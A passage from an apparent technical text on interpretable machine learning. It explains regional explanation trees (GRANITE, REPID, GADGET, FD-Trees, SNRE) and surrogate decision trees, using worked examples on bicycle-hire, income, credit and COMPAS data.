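where α is a penalty for each additional region. Without a penalty or a minimum region size, there would be a trivial solution. A region that holds a single record has an average prediction equal to that record's prediction, so every score is zero and all methods agree perfectly.

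With marginal masking, the disagreement between pure and full scores in the example is 18, since X₁ and X₂ each contribute an average squared difference of 9. Several splits could reduce it:

| Split | Disagreement in each region |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| X₂ = 1 or −1 | 0 |
| X₁ above or below 0 | 6.5 |
| X₃ = 1 or −1 | 18 |
| X₄ above or below 0 | 18 |

Splitting on X₂ turns the interaction into a fixed slope of 3 or −3 for X₁, whereas splitting on X₁ only narrows the range over which X₁ can change the effect of X₂.

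When features are independent, this local disagreement equals the difference between each feature's full and pure effects on the variance, summed over all features. The equality can fail when features are correlated. In the example, the local disagreement is 18 but the variance-based sum is 26, because the covariance of X₃ and X₄ enters their full effects. A tree that aligns local scores can therefore differ from one that aligns global importance.

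### The algorithm

Nobody can search every possible partition, so GRANITE grows a decision tree in roughly the same way as CART:

1. Take a sample of N records. For every feature and every ordered pair of records, replace that feature's value in one record with its value in the other, and store the model's prediction.
2. Divide each feature's values into B bins and treat the bin edges as candidate thresholds.
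3. For each candidate, compute the disagreement in both resulting regions from the stored predictions, and add the two numbers.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest total and repeat steps 2 to 4 inside each region.
5. Stop at the maximum depth, when the disagreement falls below α, or when a region has too few records to divide again.
6. Work back from the leaves and undo any split whose reduction in disagreement doesn't justify the penalty for the extra regions.

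The defaults are α = 0.05, at least 20 records per region and B = 40. The user chooses the maximum depth.

Step 1 makes the rest of the procedure practical because the algorithm can reuse its predictions. For one feature, these predictions form a table with N rows and N columns. Averaging along a row gives the masked prediction when we keep only that feature, and averaging down a column gives the masked prediction when we keep all the others. We compute pure and full effects from these two averages. To get the scores for a smaller region, the algorithm selects the rows and columns of the records inside it, without calling the model again.

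Computing Shapley values would take many more masked predictions than computing pure and full effects, so GRANITE usually minimises the gap between those two effects. This also brings SHAP values closer to both, because the three scores differ only in how they weight the same interaction terms. If the gap is zero for every record and the features are independent, all the interaction terms are zero and the three scores are identical.

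Another advantage of tree regions is that each leaf is a box, so combining feature values from two records in the same leaf gives a point that is also in that leaf. This isn't always true for regions of other shapes. The combined point can still be unrealistic if the features are correlated within the box.

The running time grows at most in proportion to 2^depth · d² · N² · B, where d is the number of features, N the number of records and B the number of bins. A tree has up to about 2^depth nodes to split. Each node has about d·B candidate splits, and scoring each one takes on the order of d·N² operations, because there are d tables of N² predictions. With ten features, 1,000 records, 40 bins and a depth of three, the product is 32 billion.

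Actual trees take less work, because deeper nodes hold fewer records. If a split divides the records evenly, each half has a quarter of the original pairs, so each level takes about half the work of the one above. In timing experiments on synthetic data, Herbinger and colleagues found the expected quadratic growth with d and N, but not the expected growth with depth. They attribute the difference to the penalty, which stops many branches early. Storing the predictions for 1,000 records and 30 features took at most ten seconds.

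### Reading the scores with the splits

After the split on X₂, the model in the region X₂ = 1 is 3·X₁ + X₃ + 2·X₄. Under marginal masking, the scores at x = (1, 1, 1, 2) are 3, 0, 1 and 4, whether we use pure effects, SHAP values or full effects. They sum to 8, which is the prediction minus the region's average prediction, which is zero.

X₂ now has a score of zero because its value never changes inside the region, so it can't explain any difference between records there. The model still depends on X₂, which had a SHAP value of 1.5 and a full effect of 3 before the split, but the tree now represents that influence through its split on X₂. In the region X₂ = −1, the same X₁ = 1 has a score of −3, so the score of 3 makes sense only together with the condition X₂ = 1. Similarly, working day gets no importance within regions that contain only working days, even though the rental model's forecasts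 follow a different pattern on other days.

Conditional scores still disagree at this point. X₃, for example, scores 3 as a pure effect and 0.04 as a full effect. A further split on X₃ removes the correlation, because only the mean of X₄ depends on X₃. In the region X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 1, all six combinations of masking and interaction rule give scores of 3, 0, 0 and 2.

The scores of X₃ and X₄ have changed from 1 and 4 to 0 and 2, although the model and the input are the same. This is because the region's average prediction is 3 rather than 0, so the scores now account for a difference of 5 instead of 8. Regional scores always describe a prediction relative to the average in its own region, so comparing two regions requires their averages as well as the scores.

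### How the objective developed

Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018), in *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning*, grew a tree directly on attribution scores. Their method, GIRP, starts with a table that has one row per record and one column per feature, filled with scores from any local method. For each candidate split on feature i, it calculates the difference between the average scores of feature i on the two sides, then chooses the split with the largest absolute difference. To choose the size of the tree, GIRP repeatedly removes the branches with the weakest splits and keeps the version whose differences are best preserved on held-out data.

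This objective maximizes contrast between regions rather than agreement within them, and it can miss interactions entirely. In the four-feature example, X₁ and X₂ each have a marginal SHAP value of 1.5·X₁·X₂. This averages zero on both sides of any split on X₁ or X₂, so these splits have zero strength. Splitting X₄ at zero produces a difference of about 4.7. GIRP would therefore split on X₄, where all the interaction rules already agree under marginal masking. The difference also doesn't depend on how many records are on each side, so a split that cuts off a few extreme records can be chosen.

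*VINE* (Britton, 2019) introduced the term "regional explanations" for descriptions of how a model treats a substantial subset of the data. Britton's example is a bicycle-hire model in which temperature raises ridership, but matters less on weekdays. VINE takes the ICE curves for one feature and groups those with similar slopes. For each group, it then looks for a single split that separates the group from the rest, and it merges groups with nearly the same split. In GRANITE's terms, the grouping reduces the distance between a full effect (the slope of an individual curve) and a pure effect (the average slope in its group).

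This approach describes the groups only after forming them, so a single split may fit a group badly, and splits for different groups can overlap. The user also has to choose the number of groups. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) reports a test in which two groups separated the curves sensibly. When five were requested, VINE merged them into three, and two of those still contained curves with clearly different shapes.

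REPID avoids this mismatch by using the splits themselves to form the groups. For one feature of interest, it works as follows:

1. Compute each record's ICE curve on the same grid of values.
2. Subtract each curve's own mean. This removes the effects of the other features that don't involve the feature of interest.
3. For each candidate split on another feature, add up the squared distances between the curves and the average curve on their side.
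4. Choose the split with the smallest sum, and repeat inside each region.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that this sum depends only on interactions with the feature of interest. Correlation between that feature and the others doesn't affect the splits, because every curve covers the whole grid, even values that are unrealistic for its record.

One test of REPID used a random forest trained on 500 records from a known function, in which the slope of x₂ was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on the values of x₃ and x₁. According to the function's formula, x₃ accounts for 80% of the variance of this slope and x₁ for 20%. REPID split on x₃ first, which removed 83.5% of the variation between curves, and then on x₁ in both halves, which removed another 14%. The reduction from each split therefore also measures how strongly x₂ interacts with the feature used for the split.

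REPID grows a separate tree for each feature of interest, so the hour and temperature effects in the rental model could have different regions. GADGET, from the 2023 paper on feature effects by Herbinger and colleagues, combines the same kind of sum across several features and grows one tree for all of them. The user specifies which features need clear effect curves and which the tree may split on. GADGET works with centred ICE curves, SHAP values or the local differences behind ALE, because each contains only terms that involve the feature in question.

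Herbinger and colleagues prove that, with enough splits, GADGET can remove all the interaction-related variation if the tree is allowed to split on every feature that interacts with the features of interest. They add that users will rarely want to split that far, because many small regions are hard to interpret.

These methods all address interactions, while transformation trees, which Christoph Molnar and colleagues published in 2023, address correlation. They look for regions where one feature's distribution no longer depends on the other features. This brings permutation importance closer to conditional importance, since both mask one feature and keep the rest. Herbinger and colleagues observe that it doesn't directly align partial dependence with M plots, which keep one feature and mask the rest. Partial dependence and M plots also agree if the feature becomes fully independent of the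 others.

### Lack of additivity

FD-Trees, the method of Laberge and colleagues, use a more general objective called lack of additivity. Any measure of this must meet three conditions. It must be zero if the model is a sum of single-feature effects throughout a box that contains the region. It must be a weighted sum of the variances of the interaction terms when features are independent. And if a feature neither interacts nor correlates with any other, changing its distribution must not change the measure.

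Many measures qualify, including the squared difference between any two of partial dependence, SHAP and the full effect behind permutation importance. Another, the cost of exclusion, is the mean squared difference between the model and the sum of its average and its main effects. The measures give different weights to an interaction among s features. The table gives the value of each measure for a single interaction with a variance of 9.

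| Measure | Weight | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of exclusion | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Full against pure | s | 18 | 27 |
| SHAP against pure | 1/s | 4.5 | 3 |
| Full against SHAP | (s − 1)²/s | 4.5 | 12 |

A tree that minimises the gap between full and pure effects gives more weight to higher-order interactions, while one that aligns SHAP with pure effects gives more to pairwise ones. Laberge and colleagues used the cost of exclusion and the gap between full and pure effects because both need only the table of recombined predictions. GADGET's version for SHAP is much slower because it recalculates the SHAP values after each split and fits a smooth curve to them for every candidate split. Its partial dependence version is another measure of lack of additivity.

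FD-Trees also restrict splits to the features with the strongest interactions. This is because, by the third condition, splitting on a feature that doesn't interact helps only if it is correlated with one that does, and the tree would then split on the correlated feature instead of the one that interacts.

Disagreement can fall even when a tree hasn't found the right regions, because predictions usually vary less within a small region, which makes all the scores smaller and closer together. Laberge and colleagues found that even random splits reduced disagreement, so they compared FD-Trees with random trees and with CART trees fitted to the predictions. FD-Trees reduced disagreement more than either.

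GRANITE covers most of these objectives as special cases:

| Method | Regions | What it minimises | Features it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | clusters | full against pure effects, using slopes | one |
| REPID | tree | full against pure effects | one |
| Transformation trees | tree | conditional against marginal distribution | one |
| GADGET | tree | full or partial against pure effects | several |
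| FD-Trees | tree | any two of pure, partial and full effects | all |
| GRANITE | tree | any two interaction rules or types of masking | all, or groups of features |

GIRP is not included because it maximises a difference between regions. GRANITE mainly adds trees for variance and loss, and trees for groups of features. With groups, the algorithm can ignore interactions inside each group, or keep all pairwise interactions and remove only those among three or more features.

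### Regions defined by sufficiency and necessity

A region can also explain when a model produces a particular output. In September 2026, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, proposed a method called SNRE that looks for an input region A and an output region B. Ideally, every input in A gives an output in B, which makes A sufficient, and every input outside A gives an output outside B, which makes A necessary. The score of a pair of regions is

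PNS(A, B) = P(F(x) in B, for x drawn from A) × P(F(x) not in B, for x drawn from outside A)

PNS stands for the probability of necessity and sufficiency, a concept from causal inference. The two probabilities multiply because the method draws the two inputs independently.

The small rental table shows how this differs from splitting for agreement. Its forecasts for working days are 400 at 8:00 and 200 at 13:00, and those for other days are 100 at 8:00 and 300 at 13:00. Let B be the forecasts of at least 300, and suppose that all four cells are equally common. If A is all working days, half the forecasts inside A are in B and half those outside are not, so PNS is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If A is working days at 8:00, every forecast inside is in B and two of the three outside are not, so PNS is 2/3. If A combines working days at 8:00 with other days at 13:00, every forecast inside is in B and none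 outside is, so PNS is 1.

GRANITE would split this table into working days and other days, because the effect of hour is simple within each group. SNRE would group the two peaks together because they have the same outcome, even though hour affects the forecast in opposite directions in them. The resulting region would show when the model forecasts high demand, but not how much each feature contributes.

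A box that contains both peaks also contains the other two cells, but SNRE's regions have curved boundaries given by quadratic equations. If we code working days and 8:00 as 1, and other days and 13:00 as −1, the product of the codes is positive only in the two peak cells, so a quadratic boundary can separate them from the other two. SNRE adjusts the boundary by gradient descent, which requires a differentiable model. It also learns a mask that selects which features appear in the equation, and fills in the rest with values from other records.

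The mask matters when features are correlated. The earlier model uses the working-day column and ignores the weekday column, yet a region defined as Monday to Friday would score well under the formula above. During training, SNRE can keep a record's weekday but take the working-day value from another record, so the weekday region loses its apparent effect. "Causal" in the paper's title refers to this kind of change to the model's inputs, not to what causes people to hire bicycles.

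Chen and colleagues compared SNRE with 17 other methods on four classification datasets, and it had the highest PNS on all of them. It scored 0.75 on the German credit data, where the next best method scored 0.72, and between 0.95 and 0.99 on the other three datasets. SNRE was trained to maximise PNS, unlike most of the other methods, so it was likely to have some advantage. The comparison doesn't show that people find quadratic boundaries easier to understand than short rules.

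### Where splitting fails

Splitting works best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, as it does between working days and other days, but many interactions are smooth and can require many regions. Suppose F = X₁·X₂, with both features independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. If we divide the range of X₂ into K equal parts, the variance of the remaining interaction is 1/K² of the original. Two regions leave 25% and four leave about 6%, but reducing it to 1% takes ten. If we add a second, unrelated interaction X₃·X₄, the regions have to divide both X₂ and X₄, so reducing the variance to 1% takes 100 regions.

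Each region needs its own set of scores or curves, so a tree with eight leaves produces up to 80 effect curves for the ten-feature rental model. GRANITE's option to leave two-feature interactions within regions can reduce the number of splits needed. Herbinger and colleagues give an example in which X₁ interacts smoothly with X₂ when X₃ is positive and with X₄ when it is negative. A single split on X₃ removes the three-way interactions, and a plot of each remaining pair shows the two-way interactions. The reader then has to interpret two-feature plots instead of simple curves.

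Curves can also jump at the edge of a region if the tree splits on the feature they describe. Laberge and colleagues warn that these jumps come from changing the comparison group at the boundary, and don't mean that the model's predictions jump there.

As in CART, greedy search can miss a good tree because a split may bring no improvement until another split follows it. One example is F = X₁·X₂·X₃, where each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. Splitting on any two of the features removes every interaction, but a single split still leaves an interaction between the other two. For REPID, with X₁ as the feature of interest, the first split brings no improvement, so the search stops immediately.

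The choice of objective can make this worse. In this example, the disagreement between SHAP and pure effects is 1/3 before any split. Splitting on X₃ raises it to 1/2 in each region, while splitting on an irrelevant fourth feature leaves it at 1/3, so a greedy search would choose the irrelevant feature over X₃. GRANITE is less vulnerable than methods that stop as soon as a split fails to help, because it keeps growing the tree and prunes it afterwards, but it may still use up its permitted depth on unhelpful splits. Laberge and colleagues suggest looking several splits ahead, which requires more computation.

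Memory is another limit, because the number of stored predictions grows with the square of the sample size. For 1,000 rental records and ten features, the 10 million predictions take up about 80 megabytes at eight bytes each. All 17,000 records would require 2.9 billion predictions and about 23 gigabytes. The GRANITE experiments used samples of 1,000 to 2,000 records to find the regions, and the FD-Trees experiments used 600. Once the regions are fixed, computing the scores takes less memory because each region needs only its own pairs, so the final explanations can use more of the data. The boundaries still depend on the original sample, and with 600 records, a region three splits deep may contain only about 75.

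## What regional explanations show about trained models

On the bicycle-hire data, a tree with at most eight regions removes most of the disagreement between attribution methods. Herbinger and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), a random forest (an average of many separately grown trees) and a neural network on this data. They used GRANITE to find the regions on the training data, then measured the remaining disagreement on the test data. Testing on new records matters because a tree can find splits that fit only the training data. They repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

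For the boosted trees, the disagreement between ICE curves and partial dependence fell to 30% of its original size at depth one, 12% at depth two and 4% at depth three. The table gives the percentage of disagreement left in four comparisons, as a range across the three models.

| Methods compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence | 26–30 | 10–12 | 3–4 |
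| Permutation importance and its pure counterpart | 36–42 | 12–16 | 3–6 |
| M plots and partial dependence | 36–37 | 15–18 | 11–16 |
| Conditional and permutation importance | 21–26 | 6–10 | 2–5 |

The weakest result is for effect curves under conditional and marginal masking (M plots and partial dependence). At depth three, 11% of the disagreement between the two curves remained for the boosted trees and the neural network, and 16% for the random forest. These figures also varied more between seeds.

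After splitting, the importance scores under the two kinds of masking were much closer, probably because of a single feature. Working day ranks second in permutation importance but scores zero in conditional importance, because weekday and holiday together determine it. After a split on working day, both of its scores are zero. The M plots differ from partial dependence mainly for month and the weather features, whose correlations are more gradual, so a few splits weaken those correlations without removing them.

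If the table's percentages refer to squared differences, as in the paper's theorem on full and pure effects, then a remaining 4% means the typical gap is still a fifth of its original size.

### Why the comparison needs a control

A fall in disagreement doesn't prove that a tree has chosen good splits, because scores usually shrink in smaller regions. Suppose one method gives a feature a score of 10 and another gives it 6, a squared difference of 16. If a split halves both scores, the squared difference falls by 75% to 4, even though the second score is still 60% of the first.

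The earlier FD-Trees study (2024) tested for this effect. Laberge and colleagues trained random forests and boosted trees on six datasets with five seeds each, which gave 60 models. For each model they grew nine trees (three objectives at three depths), or 540 in total. The controls were random trees and CART trees.

CART is the more demanding control because it splits the data into regions where the predictions are as similar as possible, which directly shrinks the scores. It produced the smallest scores, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement more than either control, and both differences were statistically significant. The choice among the three objectives mattered less because they often performed about equally. Where they differed, minimising the gap between full and pure effects worked best.

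The GRANITE experiment has no control of either kind. If its percentages refer to squared differences, the fall to 30% at depth one would also result if every score shrank to 55% of its size while the relative disagreement between methods stayed the same. Shrinkage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because FD-Trees, which use very similar objectives, beat both controls, and bicycle hire was one of their six datasets. But the FD-Trees study didn't compare conditional with marginal masking, so it is unclear how much of GRANITE's improvement on that comparison comes from well-chosen splits.

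### What the bicycle regions revealed

The regions explain why partial dependence gives working day no importance while permutation importance ranks it second. Working days have commuting peaks and other days have an afternoon peak, but their average forecasts over all hours are about the same, so the partial dependence plot for working day is nearly flat. Permutation importance shuffles the working day column, which gives many records the wrong daily pattern and makes the forecasts much worse.

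Every FD-Tree grown on this dataset split on working day first, although the later splits varied. GADGET made the same first split when Herbinger and colleagues applied it to a random forest with a slightly different set of features. That split alone removed 88% of the interaction-related variation in the effects of hour and working day.

Later splits mostly separate the early morning from the rest of the day. One FD-Tree divided working days at 6:00 and other days at 9:00. In GRANITE's early-morning region for working days, all the effect curves are flat, so the forecast barely changes with temperature, humidity or any other feature. A global temperature curve averages these hours with hours when temperature affects the forecast considerably.

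The importance rankings also change between regions. After the early morning, temperature accounts for more of the variance in forecasts than year (2011 or 2012) does on non-working days, but less on working days.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from a smooth interaction between hour and temperature. When Herbinger and colleagues set GRANITE to leave two-feature interactions in place, it split only on working day. The plots for the two regions show that temperature has less effect in the morning and at night, and more during commuting hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

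### Income, credit, aviation and medicine

The Adult dataset is a standard benchmark for predicting from demographic data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. All the FD-Trees for random forests on this dataset first separated married people from everyone else. Over the whole dataset, partial dependence matched the SHAP values for age and education poorly, but the two methods agreed much more closely within each group.

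The age scores tend to be negative for young people in both groups, and more strongly negative for those who are married. At older ages, the scores become negative for married people but stay positive for unmarried people. Since each score is relative to its own group's average, an older married person with a negative score can still have a higher forecast than an older unmarried person.

Laberge and colleagues found a more puzzling reversal in a model that predicts credit default using records of 30,000 clients of a Taiwanese bank. A late payment in August raises the predicted risk for clients who paid on time in September but lowers it for those who also paid late in September. The regions reveal this reversal but not its cause, and the researchers say they know too little about the data to explain the model's behaviour fully.

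In an industrial project with the helicopter manufacturer Bell Textron, a team trained neural networks on about 74 hours of flight data to predict the load on a pitch link, a heavily stressed part that needs frequent inspection. The team split the data once, by how far forward the pilot held the cyclic control. Altitude affected the predicted load more when the control was further forward, which usually means the helicopter is flying fast. Bell Textron's experts agreed with this interpretation. Their agreement makes the explanation plausible, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and suggests that the model had learned something real. It is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because a model can give sensible predictions for other reasons.

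In 2026, Herbinger and colleagues used GRANITE to measure the importance of groups of features in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes over a year. Across all patients, body measurements (body mass index and blood pressure) were slightly more important than laboratory values, but among patients with a low body mass index, laboratory values were by far the most important group. The dataset has only 442 patients, so the results for each region are based on few people.

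### Ethnicity in a model of reoffending risk

COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica collected its scores for thousands of defendants. Herbinger and colleagues used 3,373 of these records to train a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to predict whether a defendant's score for violent reoffending was high or low. The classifier's five features were age, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony, ethnicity and gender.

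Over the whole dataset, partial dependence showed only a slightly higher predicted risk for African-American defendants than for white defendants. GADGET then split the data by age, at about 32, and by the number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the interaction-related variation. The ethnic difference was still small among older defendants with few prior crimes and younger defendants with many. It was larger among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few, but averaging over all defendants had diluted these larger differences.

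The plots change a defendant's recorded ethnicity while keeping the other four features fixed, so they show that the model uses ethnicity. It is less certain that this is a learned bias, and Herbinger and colleagues call it only a potential one. Ethnicity could partly stand in for information that affected the COMPAS scores but is missing from the five features. The researchers also caution that their model imitates the scores, so its behaviour doesn't support conclusions about COMPAS itself.

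The contrast between the four groups may also come partly from measuring risk as a probability. The larger differences appear in the groups whose predicted risk is neither very low nor very high. If ethnicity added the same 0.5 to every defendant's log-odds, a risk of 5% would rise to 8%, but a risk of 50% would rise to 62%. The model could therefore add the same amount for ethnicity in all four groups and still produce this pattern. Even so, some defendants would receive a predicted risk 12 percentage points higher, and the overall average would understate this increase.

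### Agreement is not faithfulness

Practitioners have good reason to want explanations that agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists about their daily work. Of the 19 who answered a question about conflicting explanations, 14 had encountered them. Some chose between them by criteria such as how easy the method was to implement or how recently it was published.

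However, methods can agree and all be misleading. Partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance usually all use marginal masking, so strange predictions for unrealistic inputs will affect all three, and comparing them won't reveal the problem. Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues, who train models so that their explanations agree, concede in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) that consensus alone doesn't make a model more interpretable. They see agreement as a sanity check, because the choice of method matters less when the methods agree.

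Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so we can assess it only against a definite claim about the model. Pure and full effects answer different questions, so both can be faithful even when they disagree. If they agree throughout a region, this supports the further claim that the model there is close to a sum of single-feature effects. We can test that claim by adding up the effects and comparing the total with the model's predictions for new records. Agreement between these methods is therefore best treated as a measure of how weak the interactions are, not as independent confirmation, because the methods are all built from the same masked predictions.

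Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes more agreement is better. They defend this assumption by arguing that people struggle to interpret interactions among many features, so partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance are trustworthy only where they agree. In a model of a bank's marketing calls, the explanations still disagreed widely in two regions at depth three, and the researchers suggest that it may be safer not to explain those regions. Their claim that trust requires agreement is easier to defend than the claim that agreement is enough for trust.

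They also recognise that disagreement can be informative, and cite work by Adrian Stando and colleagues that uses it to detect irregularities in models or data. For example, the two scores for working day conflict. Its high permutation importance shows that the model relies on the column, while its zero conditional importance shows that other columns contain the same information. An analyst who sees both scores learns that a fault in the column would harm this model, but that a retrained model could do without it. Inside the regions, both scores are zero, so they no longer provide evidence that the column is redundant.

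Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a tree has split on the right features. Herbinger and colleagues checked GADGET's splits on data from functions they had written themselves. In one function, the features were independent, and the slope of one feature depended on a nested series of conditions. Using partial dependence on a boosted-tree model, GADGET found the correct second-level splits in 90% of 30 runs.

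In another function, the slope of x₁ changed sign with x₃. GADGET always split on x₃ first when the correlation between the two features was 0.7 or less. At a correlation of 0.9, it wrongly split on x₁ first in 30% of runs when it used partial dependence on a neural network. It never did so with accumulated local effects, which rely less on unrealistic inputs.

### The cost to readers

A tree of depth three can replace one importance ranking with eight, and readers must also track the conditions that define each region. Laberge and colleagues accept that this is harder to read and call it "a necessary price to pay" for faithful insight. As a simpler alternative, they suggest showing the global rankings from partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance side by side, so that readers can treat large gaps between them as a warning of interactions.

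Shallow trees are another compromise. For the boosted-tree rental model, the first split removed 70% of the disagreement between ICE curves and partial dependence and added one ranking. Going from depth two to depth three removed only another 8 percentage points and could add four rankings.

The number of plots to read grows quickly when many features interact. For a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, GRANITE produced eight regions and therefore 64 effect curves, which Herbinger and colleagues describe as overwhelming. Allowing two-feature interactions within regions reduced the number of regions to four. However, each region then has eight single-feature curves and 28 possible pairs, which makes 144 plots across the four regions. This saves effort only if the reader looks at just the strongest pairs. Some higher-order interactions also remained in two of the four regions.

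Another approach is to discard features before growing the tree. Herbinger and colleagues tried this on a spam filter that used 57 features. They first removed the features whose ICE curves all had nearly the same shape, which left 30. They then shuffled the spam labels and refitted the model 200 times to see how much the curves vary when there is nothing to learn. Only 12 features had curves that varied more than this in the original model. GADGET divided the data into five regions, which reduced the interaction-related variation in those 12 features by 67%. This leaves 12 plots instead of 57, though each needs up to five curves. A full account of the model would also have to include any discarded features that affect the predictions without interacting.

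Research on how people read explanations gives only indirect evidence about whether regions are worth the effort. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues that even a single ranking of dozens of features is too much, because people tend to stop at the first satisfactory explanation. It recommends showing typical examples, each reduced to a few relevant features. A regional explanation with short conditions and only the top few scores would partly address this concern.

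In *FINCH*, Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025) had five machine learning experts test an interactive tool that starts from one record and narrows the data to similar records, for example to weekends and then to winter weekends. All five quickly understood subsets based on one feature, though some needed help when the tool added more features. They all struggled with a view that separated main effects from interactions, and only three eventually felt they understood it. This gives some support to replacing interaction terms with conditions, but the sample was very small and the subsets were not leaves of a tree.

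A larger study, *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), had 213 participants work with Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Participants reported less mental demand and effort with explanations than without them, so extra information doesn't always make a task feel harder. Overall task load did not differ significantly between the three formats. Neither study tested whether people predict a model's behaviour better with one ranking per region than with a single global ranking.

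## Decision trees trained to imitate a model

Regional explanations take their scores from the original model, whereas a surrogate tree replaces it and makes nearly the same predictions. People read the tree's splits and leaves as an account of how the model works. Growing the tree requires only the model's predictions, so the method works for a neural network, a forest or a vendor's system that outsiders can only query. The drawback is that the explanation describes the tree, and it applies to the model only as far as the two are alike.

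### Growing a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect a set of inputs, usually the training records without their outcomes.
2. Get the model's prediction for each input.
3. Grow a tree that treats these predictions as the values to predict.
4. Compare the tree with the model on inputs that played no part in step 3.

Unlike real outcomes, labels from the model contain no random noise, because the model always gives the same answer for the same input. There is also no limit to how many an analyst can get. An analyst who runs short of records deep in the tree can make up new inputs and query the model.

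For numerical predictions, the usual measure of fidelity in step 4 is

R² = 1 − Σ (F(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (F(xᵢ) − F̄)²

where g is the surrogate and F̄ is the average of the model's predictions. R² is 1 if the surrogate matches the model exactly, 0 if it does no better than always predicting F̄, and negative if it does worse. Because the errors are squared, a high R² can sound better than it is. For the bicycle-hire model, an R² of 0.96 would still leave a typical gap of about 35 rentals an hour.

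### Constants or linear models in the leaves

CART puts a single number in each leaf, so it needs four leaves to reproduce the small rental table. Its first split, on working day, gives an R² of only 0.2. A tree with a linear model in each leaf needs two: 400 − 40·(hour − 8) for working days and 100 + 40·(hour − 8) for other days. Each leaf then contains an attribution as well as a prediction.

These leaf models contain only main effects. If they get the main effects right, any remaining error must come from interactions, so the splits tend to separate regions where a feature has different effects. Trees grown to reduce interactions are similar, but they keep the original model's predictions, while a surrogate's coefficients only approximate them. With linear leaves, the main effects must also be straight lines for this to hold. Real rentals peak twice on a working day, so a tree with linear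 leaves would have to split on hour several times just to follow the curve. Splines or other curved leaf models avoid these extra splits.

Four methods of this kind are SLIM, GUIDE, MOB and CTree. Hu and colleagues designed SLIM (surrogate locally interpretable models) for imitating other models, while the other three began as ways of modelling real outcomes. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, were, to their knowledge, the first to examine whether those three also work as surrogates. One of their test functions shows how the methods choose a split:

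F(x) = X₁ + 4·X₂ + 3·X₂·X₃

All three features are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best linear model without splits is X₁ + 4·X₂, which leaves an error of 3·X₂·X₃.

SLIM searches for splits the same way CART does. For every feature and threshold, it fits a linear model to the records on each side and adds up the squared errors. It then keeps the split with the lowest total. It stops when the best split reduces the error by less than a chosen fraction. Fitting two models for every candidate is slow, and the search is likely to be biased, like CART's, toward features with many distinct values.

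GUIDE, MOB and CTree reduce this bias by choosing the feature with a statistical test before searching for a threshold. GUIDE uses the sign of the error, which shows whether the linear model's prediction is too low or too high for a record. It groups each feature's values and tests whether the share of positive errors differs between groups. In the example, the error is positive as often as negative at every value of X₃, so this test detects no pattern. GUIDE therefore also tests pairs of features, and testing X₂ and X₃ together reveals the pattern, because the error is positive whenever the two have the same sign. If one feature in such a pair is categorical, GUIDE gives that one priority for the split.

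MOB (model-based recursive partitioning) tests whether the same coefficients fit all records. For each record, it calculates how far and in which direction that record's error would push each coefficient. The push on the coefficient of X₂ is proportional to the error times X₂, which is 3·X₂²·X₃, so records with a negative X₃ push it down and those with a positive X₃ push it up. MOB sorts the records by a candidate feature, adds up the pushes in that order, and tests whether the running total moves further from zero than chance would explain. It splits on the feature with the smallest p-value, at the threshold that gives the lowest squared error. If no feature passes the test after a correction for the number of features, MOB stops splitting.

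CTree (conditional inference trees) can use the same pushes, but it tests whether they are correlated with the feature. It then chooses the threshold with a second test instead of by squared error. The correlation test is better than MOB's running total at detecting gradual changes, but worse at detecting abrupt ones.

### Comparing the four methods

Herbinger and colleagues ran the four methods on three scenarios and repeated each setting 100 times. Every run used 1,000 records for training and 500 for testing. The trees imitated either a correctly specified statistical model or XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees.

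The first scenario was the function above, whose interaction is smooth. With a strict stopping rule, SLIM produced 2.3 leaves on average when imitating XGBoost and reached a test R² of 0.963. With a looser rule it reached 0.991, but needed 14.3 leaves. The other methods did about as well at a similar size:

| Method | Average leaves | Range | Test R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 14.3 | 8–17 | 0.991 |
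| GUIDE | 14.2 | 8–17 | 0.991 |
| MOB | 12.9 | 11–15 | 0.991 |
| CTree | 14.1 | 11–17 | 0.990 |

Most of SLIM's R² of 0.963 comes from linear effects. The terms of the function have variances of 1/3, 16/3 and 1, so a linear model without any splits would already have an R² of 0.85. A single split at X₃ = 0 accounts for three-quarters of the interaction's variance and raises R² to 0.9625, almost exactly what SLIM achieves. A surrogate can therefore have an R² of 0.96 and still miss a quarter of the variance of the interaction that its split is meant to represent.

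The second scenario used the function from the REPID test, in which the slope of x₂ takes one of four values, depending on x₃ and x₁, so four regions describe it exactly. At the loosest setting, SLIM and GUIDE always produced four leaves when imitating XGBoost. MOB and CTree tended to split on x₂ itself, so they needed many more leaves and still had lower fidelity. This is probably because an interaction shows up in the tests for both features involved, and a small p-value doesn't indicate which feature would give the cleaner split. SLIM tries the splits and compares the results, while GUIDE's preference for categorical features happens to suit this function. In the third scenario, which mixed smooth and abrupt interactions, SLIM and GUIDE were slightly ahead.

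To measure stability, the researchers grew trees on different samples and compared the regions with the Rand index. It considers every pair of records in an evaluation set:

Rand index = (pairs together in both trees + pairs apart in both trees) / all pairs

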